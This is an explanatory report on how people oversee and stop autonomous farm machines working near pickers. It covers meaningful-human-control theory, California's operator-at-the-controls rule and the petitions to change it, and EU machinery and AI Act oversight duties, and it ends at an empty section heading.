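# Human oversight of AI systems that work alongside farm workers

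## What it means for farm workers to control automated machinery

Human oversight of farm machinery is how people direct, watch, limit and stop machines that do farm work partly or wholly by themselves. It matters most where people and machines share the same space, such as a strawberry field where a robot fetches crates from pickers, an orchard where a sprayer drives itself between the trees, or a barn where robots milk the cows. Farmers have long had machines that automate a single function, such as steering a tractor in a straight line. Newer machines use cameras and machine learning (software that learns from examples to recognise a weed, a fruit or a person) to determine where to drive, what to spray and when to stop.

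*Cognitive factors that affect the adoption of autonomous agriculture* (Devitt, 2021) sorts automated farm machines by how much they decide. An automatic machine follows fixed rules, like a tractor on auto-steer. A partially autonomous machine perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions, while people set its goals and limits. A fully autonomous machine would choose its own higher-level direction, and Devitt knew of none in agriculture. Nearly all the farm robots that people call "autonomous" are only partially autonomous, so people still set their goals, but the workers beside them may not be able to control them.

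### The machines and what they do near people

Driverless tractors are the heaviest of these machines. U.S. Sugar, a Florida producer, runs five John Deere tractors day and night to prepare and cultivate its cane fields, and one person at a command station oversees several at once, according to Power Progress's *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026). Software now also makes adjustments that drivers used to make from the cab. Evertiq's *Sabanto, Verdant Robotics integrate autonomous tractor operation* (2026), citing a company press release, describes an implement that recognises individual plants and weeds and has the tractor adjust its speed and the implement's height without operator input. In an orchard near Faenza, Italy, a driverless sprayer weighing about a tonne turns into the next row by itself, according to Sözcü's *Ne mazot ne de sürücü gerekiyor*.

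Harvest-aid robots, which carry crates or people for pickers but do not pick, work much closer to people's bodies. Growers are adopting them to reduce walking, lifting and waiting, according to trade-show panelists quoted in FreshPlaza's *Produce robotics adoption focuses on workflow efficiency*. *Predictive Scheduling of Collaborative Mobile Robots for Improved Crop-transport Logistics* (2021) describes a field trial in which two robots served a crew of six strawberry pickers. Harvesting efficiency rose by around 10% and non-productive time fell by nearly 60%. The trial took place in one commercial field in a low-yield season, so it is weak evidence about the peak of the harvest, when crews are under the most pressure.

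Weeding and picking robots work directly on the plants. TechTarget's *AI and robotics yield bumper crops down on the farm* describes a 20-foot-wide laser weeder that a tractor pulls through the field, and flying robots that harvest apricots and apples. Milking robots stay in one place and the cows come to them, so everyone in the barn knows where the machine is.

Software that assigns work also needs human oversight. When Kubota launched a driverless orchard tractor in January 2026, its chief technology officer for North America said that real-time AI insights "will now inform tasking, labor assignments" (Power Progress, *Kubota unveils autonomous solution, concept robot*, 2026). Such software cannot physically hit anyone, but it can send a crew into a row that a sprayer is about to enter, and it can set the pace at which people work.

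### Operator, supervisor, field worker

These machines involve three groups of people. Operators drive or directly command a machine, on board or within reach of its controls. Supervisors watch one or more self-driving machines, usually from a distance, and can stop or restart them (European Union law has its own definition of this role). Field workers, who include most pickers, work near a machine without operating or supervising it.

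In a trial described in *Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a robot called Thorvald carried crates for strawberry pickers. A nearby operator drove it by remote control to whichever picker had called it, then drove it to the store once the crates were loaded. The pickers could summon the robot but not steer it. The same would be true in a commercial version with no operator, even if a supervisor watched from an office.

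Accounts of how farmers "stay in control" tend to cover only some of the people working around a machine. In TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a manager at John Deere lists what a connected tractor offers the farmer or operator: remote start from an app, live video, speed adjustment, and a notification whenever the tractor meets an obstacle or a fault. If a picker is working ten metres from such a machine, the person who brought it to the field can take over with a handset, and the supervisor can watch the camera feed and press a stop button on the screen. Both have good control, but the picker, who is the one the machine can hit, has no screen or button and may not know whether it has detected her.

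Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, identify pedestrians as a similar group around self-driving cars, since they never chose to be involved with the technology. Pickers are arguably worse placed, because they have to work in the row, while a pedestrian can cross the road to avoid a car. Rose, Lyon and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible development of autonomous robotics in agriculture*, warn of unequal power between farm managers and farm workers, and of language barriers with migrant crews. They raise both as obstacles to consulting workers about robot design, but the same obstacles would probably remain when someone needed to stop a running robot.

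### Tracking and tracing

The most developed account of what it takes for people to properly control a machine that nobody is driving comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without a theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and meant it to apply to civilian machines too. They start by observing that being present is not enough for control. A person can sit at a console, able to press a button, and still lack the information, options or training to change what matters.

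Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful human control on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails this test, because no reason would have changed their behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. On their account, meaningful human control requires that the machine respond to the reasons of the people responsible for it (tracking), and that at least one person understand it well enough to answer for what it does (tracing).

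In a hypothetical case, a robot drives down each row at set times, collects full crates and takes them to the cold store. A picker is kneeling in the row, half under the leaves, to reach the low fruit, but the robot keeps to its schedule.

Tracking concerns how a robot would respond if circumstances were different. The factual part is that the robot would register a person if one were in its path, and would not if nobody were there. A robot can do well in ordinary trials and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by responding to the snow in the wolf pictures. A detector trained on images of people standing up might likewise respond to upright shapes and miss a kneeling picker.

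Meaningful control also requires the robot to respond to the reasons of the people responsible for it. The farm wants the robot to keep to a timetable because warm strawberries spoil, but nobody responsible for it would accept a crushed hand to keep the strawberries on time. If the robot would drive on in the same way whether the row was empty or occupied, it is not responding to the need to avoid injury, and it is outside meaningful control even if it always keeps to the timetable.

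*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work that separates near reasons, such as yielding to this pedestrian now, from distant ones, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can act on every near reason and still fail to serve the distant one. Our robot could likewise brake half a metre from the picker each time and never touch her, yet wait at her heels and leave her hurrying all day to get out of its way. A collision log would show nothing wrong, even though the robot had failed to respond to the broader reason that people should be able to work there without strain.

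The theory leaves open whose reasons count. They may be a designer's or a legislator's, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say outright that a system can be under meaningful human control and pursue bad goals. A robot that served a manager who cared only about throughput could meet the theory's standard for control. So the theory won't protect the picker unless somebody first decides that her reasons count too. There is good reason to include them, because the two philosophers say control is worth protecting wherever life and physical integrity are at stake.

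Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the machine be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The same person must be able to understand both the machine and their own responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how control is lost when these are split between people. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overrates the weapon. On a farm, the manufacturer's engineers might know that the detector is weak on kneeling people but assume the farm will keep pickers clear, while the farm manager accepts responsibility for the pickers but believes the robot detects everyone.

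The same paper offers two remedies that apply well to farms. The first is that people who rely on a system have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible. A supervisor could test the robot by holding a dummy at kneeling height in the row before the shift starts. The second is to change the surroundings rather than the robot. The paper's example is a separate lane for automated cars that cannot cope with cyclists. If the robot only enters rows that the pickers have left, it does not need to recognise a kneeling body, provided the rule is followed in practice.

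The tracing condition can hold even if the picker understands nothing, because one well-trained supervisor is enough to meet it. The theory was designed to ensure that someone is responsible, and it contains much less about the person who gets hurt.

### Driving it, watching it, setting its limits

People control a machine in three main ways: they operate it directly, they supervise it and intervene, or they set limits in advance. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish these by asking what happens if the person does nothing. Under direct operation, nothing happens, because the process cannot produce an output without the contribution of the person, whom they call a gate. Under supervision, the machine carries on by default, and the person, whom they call a switch, can prevent, change or override what it does.

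When a tractor has stopped at an obstacle, the supervisor's phone may show "Resume?" and wait for an answer, or show "Resuming in 30 seconds" with a button to cancel. An older scale of automation levels puts these two arrangements, a gate and a switch, at adjacent levels, but Baum and Laux consider them different in kind. The difference matters on a farm because the phone may have no signal, in which case the tractor stays stopped with the gate but drives on with the switch.

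Even so, approval isn't the safer choice everywhere, because a supervisor who taps "Resume" forty times a day soon taps without looking. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on the same taxonomy, argues that approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

People can set some limits on a machine before it moves. *A Survey of Robotic Harvesting Systems and Enabling Technologies* (2022) describes an orchard vehicle whose user chooses the area, the speed and the rows to skip. The sprayer near Faenza stops work when the wind becomes unsuitable. An operating zone, the mapped area in which a machine may run by itself, is another such limit. Baum and Laux count these limits as human control only if people can inspect how the machine behaves in a particular place and revise the limits accordingly. On that view, a stopping distance gives the farm some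 control if the farm can lengthen it after a near miss, but a distance permanently fixed by the factory is only part of the machine's design.

Setting a machine's behaviour in advance may be the form of control that matters most for the kneeling picker. Baum and Laux observe that emergency braking in a car happens too fast for anyone to correct, but that a person can still set its sensitivity beforehand. A remote supervisor of several machines has little more time to react when a robot is a few metres from a picker. She depends instead on the protective stop, which the machine makes by itself when it detects a person, an obstacle or a fault. Whoever chose the detection distance therefore has more influence over the outcome than whoever is watching the screen.

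The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the supervisor's job as five tasks: planning the work, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from what happened. Baum and colleagues argue that as automation grows, supervisors contribute less by monitoring, because attention drifts and oddities become familiar, and more by planning beforehand and learning afterwards. Their paper is about software agents that run errands on a computer, but the argument seems to fit tractors at least as well, given that Sheridan had physical systems in mind. They would keep live intervention, and say the limits set in advance should include the conditions under which the machine must call a person. The Faenza sprayer has both a preset wind limit and, because of current rules, an operator supervising it.

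One person can hold several of these positions at once, but field workers often hold none. The simplest way to give them one is to put an emergency stop where someone on their knees can reach it. A person triggers the stop with a button or a remote device, and it overrides everything else.

### Why a field is harder than a factory

Factories solved much of this problem with fences. *Agricultural Robotics* (2018), a white paper from the British research network UK-RAS Network, notes that a factory can close off the working area while a robot runs, but fields have no such safety infrastructure. The standards developed around the factory arrangement. Rose and colleagues point out that ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, assumes a structured setting.

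Without the fence, safety depends on what the machine perceives, and farm conditions make perception and tracking harder. Devitt lists damage from weather, mud and livestock; dirt on the sensors; plants of unpredictable shape; and changing light. The Deere manager writes in TechRadar that a tractor has to tell an object blowing across the field from an animal in its path, sometimes through dust or rain. The crop also grows, so a detector that worked over low plants in April may miss a kneeling adult hidden by the canopy in July. UK-RAS Network observed in 2018 that most research trained a robot's vision once, before deployment, and did not adapt it during long-term operation.

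Poor radio coverage can cut a remote supervisor off from a machine. An industry report by Hexagon, which sells positioning technology, names weak rural mobile signal as an obstacle and calls for machines that process information on board and keep operating safely when the connection drops, according to FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds*. Until the connection returns, the supervisor can neither see the machine nor stop it, so the only control left is the limits set in advance and whatever the people on the spot can do.

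How well farm workers can control automated machinery depends on their training, the languages they read and the conditions they work in. Crews change with the season, so pickers trained one year may be gone the next. Workers who read only Bulgarian or Spanish cannot understand a warning label in English. UK-RAS Network gives gloves and wet, muddy fingers as one reason that controls suited to an office fail in a field.

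FreshPlaza reports that produce robots are advancing fastest in greenhouses, where growers can arrange crop spacing, lighting and logistics around the machinery. Like giving machines a separate lane, this adapts the surroundings to the machinery, and few open fields allow much of it.

### Is "meaningful" too vague to test?

An inspector could fairly complain that none of this can be checked, because every machine responds to some reasons of some people, and someone always understands it to some degree. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report similar complaints from critics who find the concept ill-defined, blind to the setting in which a system operates, and short of concrete guidance for designers. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) found an ambiguity in the framework that had to be resolved before anyone could put it into practice. Santoni de Sio and van den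 Hoven themselves concede part of the point, saying that the setting and its norms determine which reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is enough.

The complaint succeeds against the bare phrase. It is weaker against the versions that later researchers built from it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties of a system:

- an explicit domain, moral as well as technical, within which it may operate
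- compatible pictures, in people and machine, of the task and of each other's limits
- ability and authority that match each person's responsibility
- a link that one can follow from each action of the machine to a human decision

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that to reduce a risk, an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job. This rules out mere observers and people with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Oversight also fails, even with perfect equipment, if watching a fleet of vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

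These lists overlap heavily, and both come down to matters that someone can check by standing in a field. The test applied from here on consists of four questions:

1. **Who can see** what the machine is doing and who is near it?
2. **Who understands** what it can and cannot detect, and what it will do next?
3. **Who can stop it**, in time, from where they are?
4. **Who answers for it**, and knows that they do?

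The questions summarize the philosophy but do not replace it, and they have not been validated as a measuring instrument. They are useful because each must be answered with a name and a demonstration. For example, to show that the supervisor can stop the machine, a farm would time how long the supervisor takes to walk down the row and stop it.

These questions need to be asked separately for the operator, the supervisor and the field worker, because a machine can pass for two of them and fail for the third. It also matters how the answers combine. In the strawberry row, the picker may see the robot coming, the engineer understand its blind spot, the supervisor hold the stop button and the manager be accountable for the result. Every question is then covered by someone, but the robot still runs into the picker unless those four people can reach one another within a few seconds.

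## Finding which oversight rules apply

Some ways of supervising farm machines are common in one place but unlawful in another. California requires an operator at the controls of any farm machine that moves under its own power. From 20 January 2027, the European Union will allow a machine with nobody on it if a supervisor can follow and stop it from a distance. At U.S. Sugar in Florida, one person at a command station oversees several tractors. This arrangement resembles the European model, but in California it would become unlawful once a crew walked into the field.

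### California's operator at the controls

Section 3441(b) of Title 8, California's workplace safety code, requires all self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it is moving under its own power. The full text, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*, lets the operator ride somewhere other than the driving seat if the controls for starting, accelerating, slowing and stopping are close at hand. If the machine travels faster than 2 mph or needs more steering than the ground or a furrow provides, that position must also have steering controls.

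The operator may leave the vehicle in only one case. Some equipment is furrow-guided, meaning that the furrow itself keeps it on course, and its operator may work from the ground under four conditions:

- The operator has a good view of the machine's path and of any employees close by.
- The brake and throttle, and the steering if there is any, extend to within easy reach.
- The operator is no more than 10 feet from those controls and need not climb over anything to use them.
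- The machine goes no faster than 2 mph.

The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news outlet, describes these conditions as if any machine could use them, but the official text limits them to furrow-guided equipment. A harvest-aid robot that steers by camera or satellite probably doesn't qualify, even if it drives along a furrow. The operator also has to be close for this kind of control to work, because walking the full 10 feet takes about two seconds, and a machine at 2 mph travels about six feet in that time.

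This rule relies on the operator to see field workers and control the tractor safely around them. If a crew rides on equipment towed by a tractor and the driver can't see them, Section 3441 also requires the employer to fit either a signalling device or a device that lets the crew stop the tractor. It has no equivalent requirement for pickers working on the ground beside the tractor.

The rule is unique to California. Federal workplace law has general requirements on moving parts and safety training, but it doesn't require an operator to be at the controls of a farm machine. Berg (2019) confirmed this for California's regulators in *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441*.

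### Two petitions to change the rule

Cal/OSHA, the state's Division of Occupational Safety and Health, enforces the rule, but a separate Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board writes it. Manufacturers have twice asked the board to let machines run without an operator aboard, and it refused both times.

The Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM), a trade body, filed Petition 571 in November 2018. It asked for a new exception for autonomous equipment, provided only that farms use it "in accordance with manufacturers' instructions and guidance". The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Amended Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* (2019) includes that wording and records that the board refused the petition on 16 May 2019.

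The proposal would have made the manufacturer's manual the safety standard. Cal/OSHA therefore asked AEM for a sample manual, a list of places where the machines were in commercial use, and any data on injuries. AEM sent none of it. According to Berg, a deputy chief at Cal/OSHA, AEM said that the information did not exist and that no machine yet met ISO 18497, the international design standard for such equipment.

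Berg's team also saw two prototypes at the University of California, Davis, one for carrying people and one for carrying strawberries. The engineer in charge, Stavros Vougioukas, told them that the sensors might not prevent an injury if a worker fainted or stepped out from behind a tree. He thought that farming as a whole needed a human driver on board who could intervene. His is one of the few independent expert opinions that support California's rule so directly, though it was about 2019 sensors.

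Monarch Tractor, which makes electric tractors that can run with or without a driver, made a more careful proposal in Petition 596, filed in December 2021. California's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* lists the conditions Monarch offered. The technology would first run for 500 hours or a year with an operator on the tractor. It would then run for another 500 hours, through all four seasons, with an operator on site but off the machine, who would get an alert at every obstacle. A single close call at either stage would stop it from advancing. The tractor would have to stop completely before anyone got within seven feet of it, and it would have emergency stop buttons on both sides and at the rear.

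Those buttons would have let field workers stop the machine. The existing rule, section 3441(b), requires only that the operator be able to stop it.

Monarch also argued that the rule was unclear, since sensors and software might count as the "operator". Kernazitskas (2022), in *Board Staff Evaluation*, rejected that reading because the rule plainly assumes a person. But he noted that a driverless tractor's controls may be on a laptop or a phone, and the rule doesn't specify whether someone watching that screen is "stationed at the vehicular controls". He recommended an advisory committee to work on the wording. Cal/OSHA disagreed because it found the rule clear and wanted more evidence before anyone rewrote it.

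The board followed Cal/OSHA, finding the wording unambiguous and new rulemaking premature. It told its staff to watch Monarch's field trial, which the company was running under a temporary exemption. Monarch lost the June 2022 vote three to four, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied*.

### Fields with nobody in them

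In August 2024 Cal/OSHA sent the board a memo that changed how section 3441(b) applies in practice without changing the rule itself. Cal/OSHA interpreted the section as not covering a driverless machine where no employee can enter the "zone of danger" around it. Its jurisdiction is over places of employment, and a field without employees isn't one, as Rice Farming explains. The memo also proposed a separate class for small machines.

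Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* reported that Cal/OSHA had dropped its opposition to autonomous vehicles in farming, but for anyone who runs a crew, the change was much narrower. Orchard spraying benefits most, because workers have to keep away from the chemicals anyway. The chief operating officer of GUSS, a Californian maker of driverless sprayers, told Rice Farming that one person in a pickup at the edge of the field monitors up to eight sprayers on a laptop. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau pointed out in the same article that many kinds of farm work need people around, and the operator requirement still applies there.

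Bonterra Organic Estates runs six Thorvald robots, the model that carried crates in the strawberry trial, at a vineyard near Hopland. They treat vines with ultraviolet light over 200 acres after dark. Angela Godwin, the county's agricultural commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice that such night work fits the empty-field reading, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed that. The outlet also reports that a person in the field controls the equipment. If that person is an employee, the vineyard is not strictly empty, and the legal position depends on whether they can enter the danger zone of any of the six robots.

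The "can enter" test is harder to meet than a test of whether anyone happens to be present. A farm that relies on the memo should be able to show how it kept people out, for instance with a closed gate, a crew schedule and a check of the rows beforehand. Software that reassigns a crew mid-shift could put the farm in breach without anyone deciding to take the risk. The memo is also only Cal/OSHA's interpretation, which the agency could presumably revise more easily than the board could change the rule.

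### Where the California rule stands in October 2026

In November 2024 the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board told its staff to set up an advisory committee. The committee's first task was to plan how to collect data, according to the board's *Virtual Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Its members included manufacturers, growers, unions, farm worker organisations, state agencies and university engineers. It met three times, most recently in Salinas in August 2025.

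Press accounts differ about what came out of it. Agri-Pulse reports that the staff put four options to the board:

- Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines to run autonomously in fields with people.
- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following the stages through which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses self-driving cars.
- Require Cal/OSHA to approve every autonomous machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
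- Take no new action for now. Companies could still apply for a variance, which is permission to depart from the rule in a particular case.

The manufacturers' account, AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025), describes a draft that relied heavily on the DMV model and could have made approval take nearly a decade. According to AEM, the board "declined to vote" on 20 November 2025 and told the committee to find a faster approach. Agri-Pulse reports that the board's chair, Joe Alioto, called the staff report purely informational and said no decision would come soon.

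The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Agenda* (2025) for that day fits Agri-Pulse's account better. It lists the committee only as an "Update" among the reports, but explicitly marks another item for a vote. The agenda allowed the chair to take action on any listed matter, so a vote was possible. Most likely the staff presented options, nobody had planned to adopt one, and the board wanted more work. AEM had campaigned against the DMV model, one of four options, and had an interest in presenting the outcome as a defeat for that model.

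Little has happened in public since. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* lists the committee's next step as still to be determined. The Mendocino Voice checked every board agenda from January to the end of August 2026 and found no item on autonomous equipment. There had been no formal notice of rulemaking either, so the public had no draft to comment on. The outlet mentions regulatory options that the state had drafted but not published, which are probably the four that Agri-Pulse described, though a later version may exist.

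The board met again on 17 September 2026 and approved new first-aid rules, according to Mondaq's *Practical Implications Of California's Proposed Revisions To Emergency Medical Services And First-Aid* (2026). No report of a decision on driverless machines has followed. As of early October 2026, the operator requirement appears to be the same as it was in the 1970s, but anyone about to buy a driverless machine for use in California should check the board's latest agendas.

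### Is a person on board safer?

Growers and manufacturers argue that driverless machines protect the people who used to operate them. A driverless tractor can't crush its driver when it rolls over, and a driverless sprayer exposes nobody in the cab to chemicals. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* quotes a speaker at the 2022 hearing who argued that if you take the operator away, "you've eliminated the hazard altogether". The rule's original purpose gives this argument some support, because the rule was meant to protect operators from rollovers and stop them from jumping off moving machines, and neither risk exists when nobody is on board.

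Their main evidence is a figure from Monarch's petition, which attributed about a third of all farm deaths each year to tractor accidents. Kernazitskas accepted the reasoning for jobs such as mowing and spraying, where the operator is normally the only person present. Safety engineers rank taking the worker away from the hazard as the most effective protective measure. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables on California's Central Coast, told the board that his staff love the equipment and that it has reduced back-breaking work.

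Unions want a person who can act on the spot because they are concerned about the many people working around the machines. Berg notes that crews walk beside tractors and other mobile equipment to harvest lettuce, broccoli and corn and to lay irrigation lines. Vougioukas's 2019 opinion is the strongest expert support for the unions' position. He does not appear to have withdrawn it, although by 2022 he sided with industry advocates who wanted regulators and companies to work on standards together.

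Labour representatives on the committee seem to have pressed for data more than for any particular rule. Rob Carrion of Operating Engineers Local 3 said that more information on incidents and near misses would lead to better decisions. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers, says the unions insisted on data from Californian workplaces, which "cannot be collected under existing law". This is an opponent's account, and two of the worker organisations on the committee did not answer The Mendocino Voice's questions about it.

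Miiller is right that the rule prevents the kind of work that would show whether it is needed, though a company can apply for an experimental variance and collect data that way. By late 2025, only Monarch had gone through that process. Connie Bowen of Farmhand Ventures, which invests in farm technology, told the board that start-ups raising money on 18-month timelines would go out of business if they had to wait a year or more for a permit.

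A driver on board may not see a worker on foot. Berg's team visited a mushroom farm in Watsonville where all the vehicles had drivers. The farm was testing a proximity alarm because a large vehicle had been in a fatal accident with a worker on foot there in 2018. One death isn't enough to tell how often drivers miss people, and neither side has injury figures that compare driven machines with driverless ones.

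One side is mostly arguing about the safety of operators, and the other about the safety of pickers. An empty cab benefits operators by keeping them away from rollovers and chemicals, but a farm can get most of that benefit by running driverless machines in empty fields, which Cal/OSHA's memo already permits. The rollover and chemical arguments are therefore good reasons to keep the memo's interpretation, but they do little to justify running driverless machines among pickers. The case for that depends on whether the machine and a remote supervisor together would notice a kneeling person and stop at least as reliably as a driver would, and nobody has shown this either way.

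### The European Union's remote supervisor

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies to machines that reach the EU market from 20 January 2027. California's rule applies to the employer, while the Machinery Regulation applies mainly to the manufacturer, who must design the machine to meet the safety requirements in Annex III. Farms have separate duties to their workers under general workplace safety law, which a farm still has to meet after buying a compliant machine.

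Annex III treats a machine as autonomous mobile machinery if it has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions in its travel and working area without an operator's continuous involvement. The supervisor is the person responsible for supervising it. That supervision is remote and need not be constant, and section 3.2.4 sets out what the machine must make possible:

- The supervisor can receive information from the machine at a distance, which gives a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning.
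- The machine alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that call for intervention.
- The supervisor can stop the machine, start it, or send it to a safe position and state, but cannot drive it.
- These commands work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working.
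- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine cannot operate.

The last requirement matters most where the signal is poor. Hexagon's report called for machines that keep operating safely on their own when the connection drops, but if losing the connection deactivates the supervisory function, the machine has to halt. Annex III doesn't set a time limit in seconds, so manufacturers will have to justify how long a dropout their machine can tolerate. A farm with patchy coverage should ask for that figure before buying.

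Section 3.2.4 also doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise. One person watching eight sprayers could comply as long as each machine gives her a complete view of its operation and the required alerts, even if she couldn't act on eight alerts at once.

Under the travel rules in Annex III of the European law, an autonomous machine must either work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. Its control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is sending commands, so the picker's safety does not depend on the supervisor's reactions. Few farms can enclose an open field, so most field robots will need the detection devices.

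The rules above apply most clearly to purpose-built field robots. Driverless tractors are harder to classify because EU law generally approves tractors as vehicles, under Regulation 167/2013, and the Machinery Regulation excludes those vehicles but not the machinery mounted on them. A buyer of a driverless tractor should ask the manufacturer which regulation it followed for the autonomous functions.

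### Ergonomics as a legal requirement

Section 1.1.6 of Annex III obliges designers to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue, and physical and psychological stress as far as possible. Its principles include allowing for differences in body size, strength and stamina, avoiding a work rate set by the machine, and avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A console that requires someone to watch eight video feeds for a whole shift would be hard to reconcile with the last of these.

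The regulation adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, meaning behaviour developed through methods such as machine learning. Where relevant, these machines must respond appropriately to people's words or gestures, and must communicate their planned actions and the reasons for them in a way operators can understand. A robot that signals before it pulls away from a picker would be a simple example.

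These rules all protect the "operator", which Annex III defines as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A picker who loads crates onto a harvest-aid robot and sends it off may well count as an operator, but one the robot only drives past probably doesn't, even though it can still set her pace and make her tense.

A neighbouring requirement, section 1.3.7, partly covers the picker. Designers must deal with the risk of contact and the psychological stress of interacting with a machine, both where people work with it and where they only share its space. A robot that stays close behind the picker all day without touching her is arguably a problem under this section, though an inspector would find that much harder to prove than a missing guard.

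### Article 14 and the change of 2026

The EU's AI Act has an oversight rule of its own. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends
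- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it has decided
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 overlaps with section 3.2.4, the Machinery Regulation's supervisory function, on stopping the machine and seeing what it is doing. Article 14 also covers understanding the machine's limits, which the supervisory function mostly does not. A supervisor could have a perfect camera view of a robot and a working stop command, and still not know that its detector is poor at recognizing kneeling people.

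Under the original AI Act, Article 14 would have applied directly to many farm robots. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a listed type of product and that product needs an outside assessment. The list originally included machinery. An obvious example is a machine-learning system that detects people and triggers a robot's protective stop. Its manufacturer would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and machinery law for the same component.

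Regulation 2026/1744 took machinery out of this direct regime so that manufacturers would deal with one set of requirements instead of two overlapping sets. The European Commission is to add equivalent requirements to machinery law through a delegated act, a detailed rule it makes under powers the legislators gave it. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

Trade unions objected that the change weakens protection. Their objection has limited force on timing, because the AI Act's own duties for AI in other regulated products also begin on 2 August 2028. It has more force on content, because the Commission has yet to settle in the delegated act what "equivalent" means. Supervisors will lose little if the Commission carries over Article 14's duties on understanding and automation bias, which machinery law lacked, but they will lose those duties if it decides that a camera view and a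 stop command already amount to oversight. Either way, a robot that goes on sale in early 2027 will have to meet section 3.2.4 but no version of Article 14.

Article 14 would have given the picker little direct help because it concerns the people assigned to oversee a system, and nobody assigns her that job.

### Software that assigns or monitors workers

Software that manages people stays under the AI Act. The Act's Annex III, which is unrelated to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, lists employment as a high-risk use. This category includes AI systems that make decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate how people perform. The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027.

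Under the wording on tasks, software that sends a crew to the rows with the most ripe fruit, whoever is in the crew, probably falls outside the category, but software that sends the fastest pickers to the best rows because it has recorded their speed falls inside it. A harvest-aid robot can come under both regimes. The Machinery Regulation covers its movement, and if its crate counts are used to rank pickers, the ranking software counts as employment software.

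An employer who uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace. The duty to tell workers is one of the few rules in this area that gives field workers something directly, although only information.

California's SB 947 covers some uses of these systems. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). Employers, including farm labour contractors, may not discipline or dismiss anyone by relying solely on an automated system. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must check the decision against the underlying data or other evidence, and the employer must give the worker written notice afterwards. The statute doesn't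 define "primarily". It requires human review only for discipline or dismissal, so software that sets the pace or assigns the rows seems not to need review until a worker faces discipline or dismissal for falling behind.

### Which duty applies

The table gives the position in early October 2026. A single product may fall under more than one row.

| Machine or software | Place | Workers present? | Duty that follows |
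|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propelled machine | California | Yes | Operator at the controls, on the machine, unless Cal/OSHA grants a variance |
| Furrow-guided machine at 2 mph or less | California | Yes | Operator may be on the ground, within 10 feet of the controls and with a clear view |
| Driverless machine | California | No, and none can enter the danger zone | No operator needed on Cal/OSHA's 2024 reading; the farm must keep people out |
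| Driverless machine | Other US states | Yes or no | No federal operator rule; general duties on guarding and training; check state law |
| Autonomous mobile machinery sold from 20 January 2027 | EU | Yes or no | Supervisory function, plus an enclosed zone or detection of people; for tractors, check Regulation 167/2013 |
| AI safety component in such machinery | EU | Yes or no | Machinery Regulation first; equivalents of the AI Act's requirements by 2 August 2028 |
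| Software that evaluates workers, or assigns tasks by their behaviour or traits | EU | Wherever they work | AI Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14, from 2 December 2027 |
| Software used to discipline or dismiss workers | California | Wherever they work | No decision by software alone, and human review where the employer relies mainly on it, from 1 July 2027 |

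## Deciding what the machine may decide and what stays with a person

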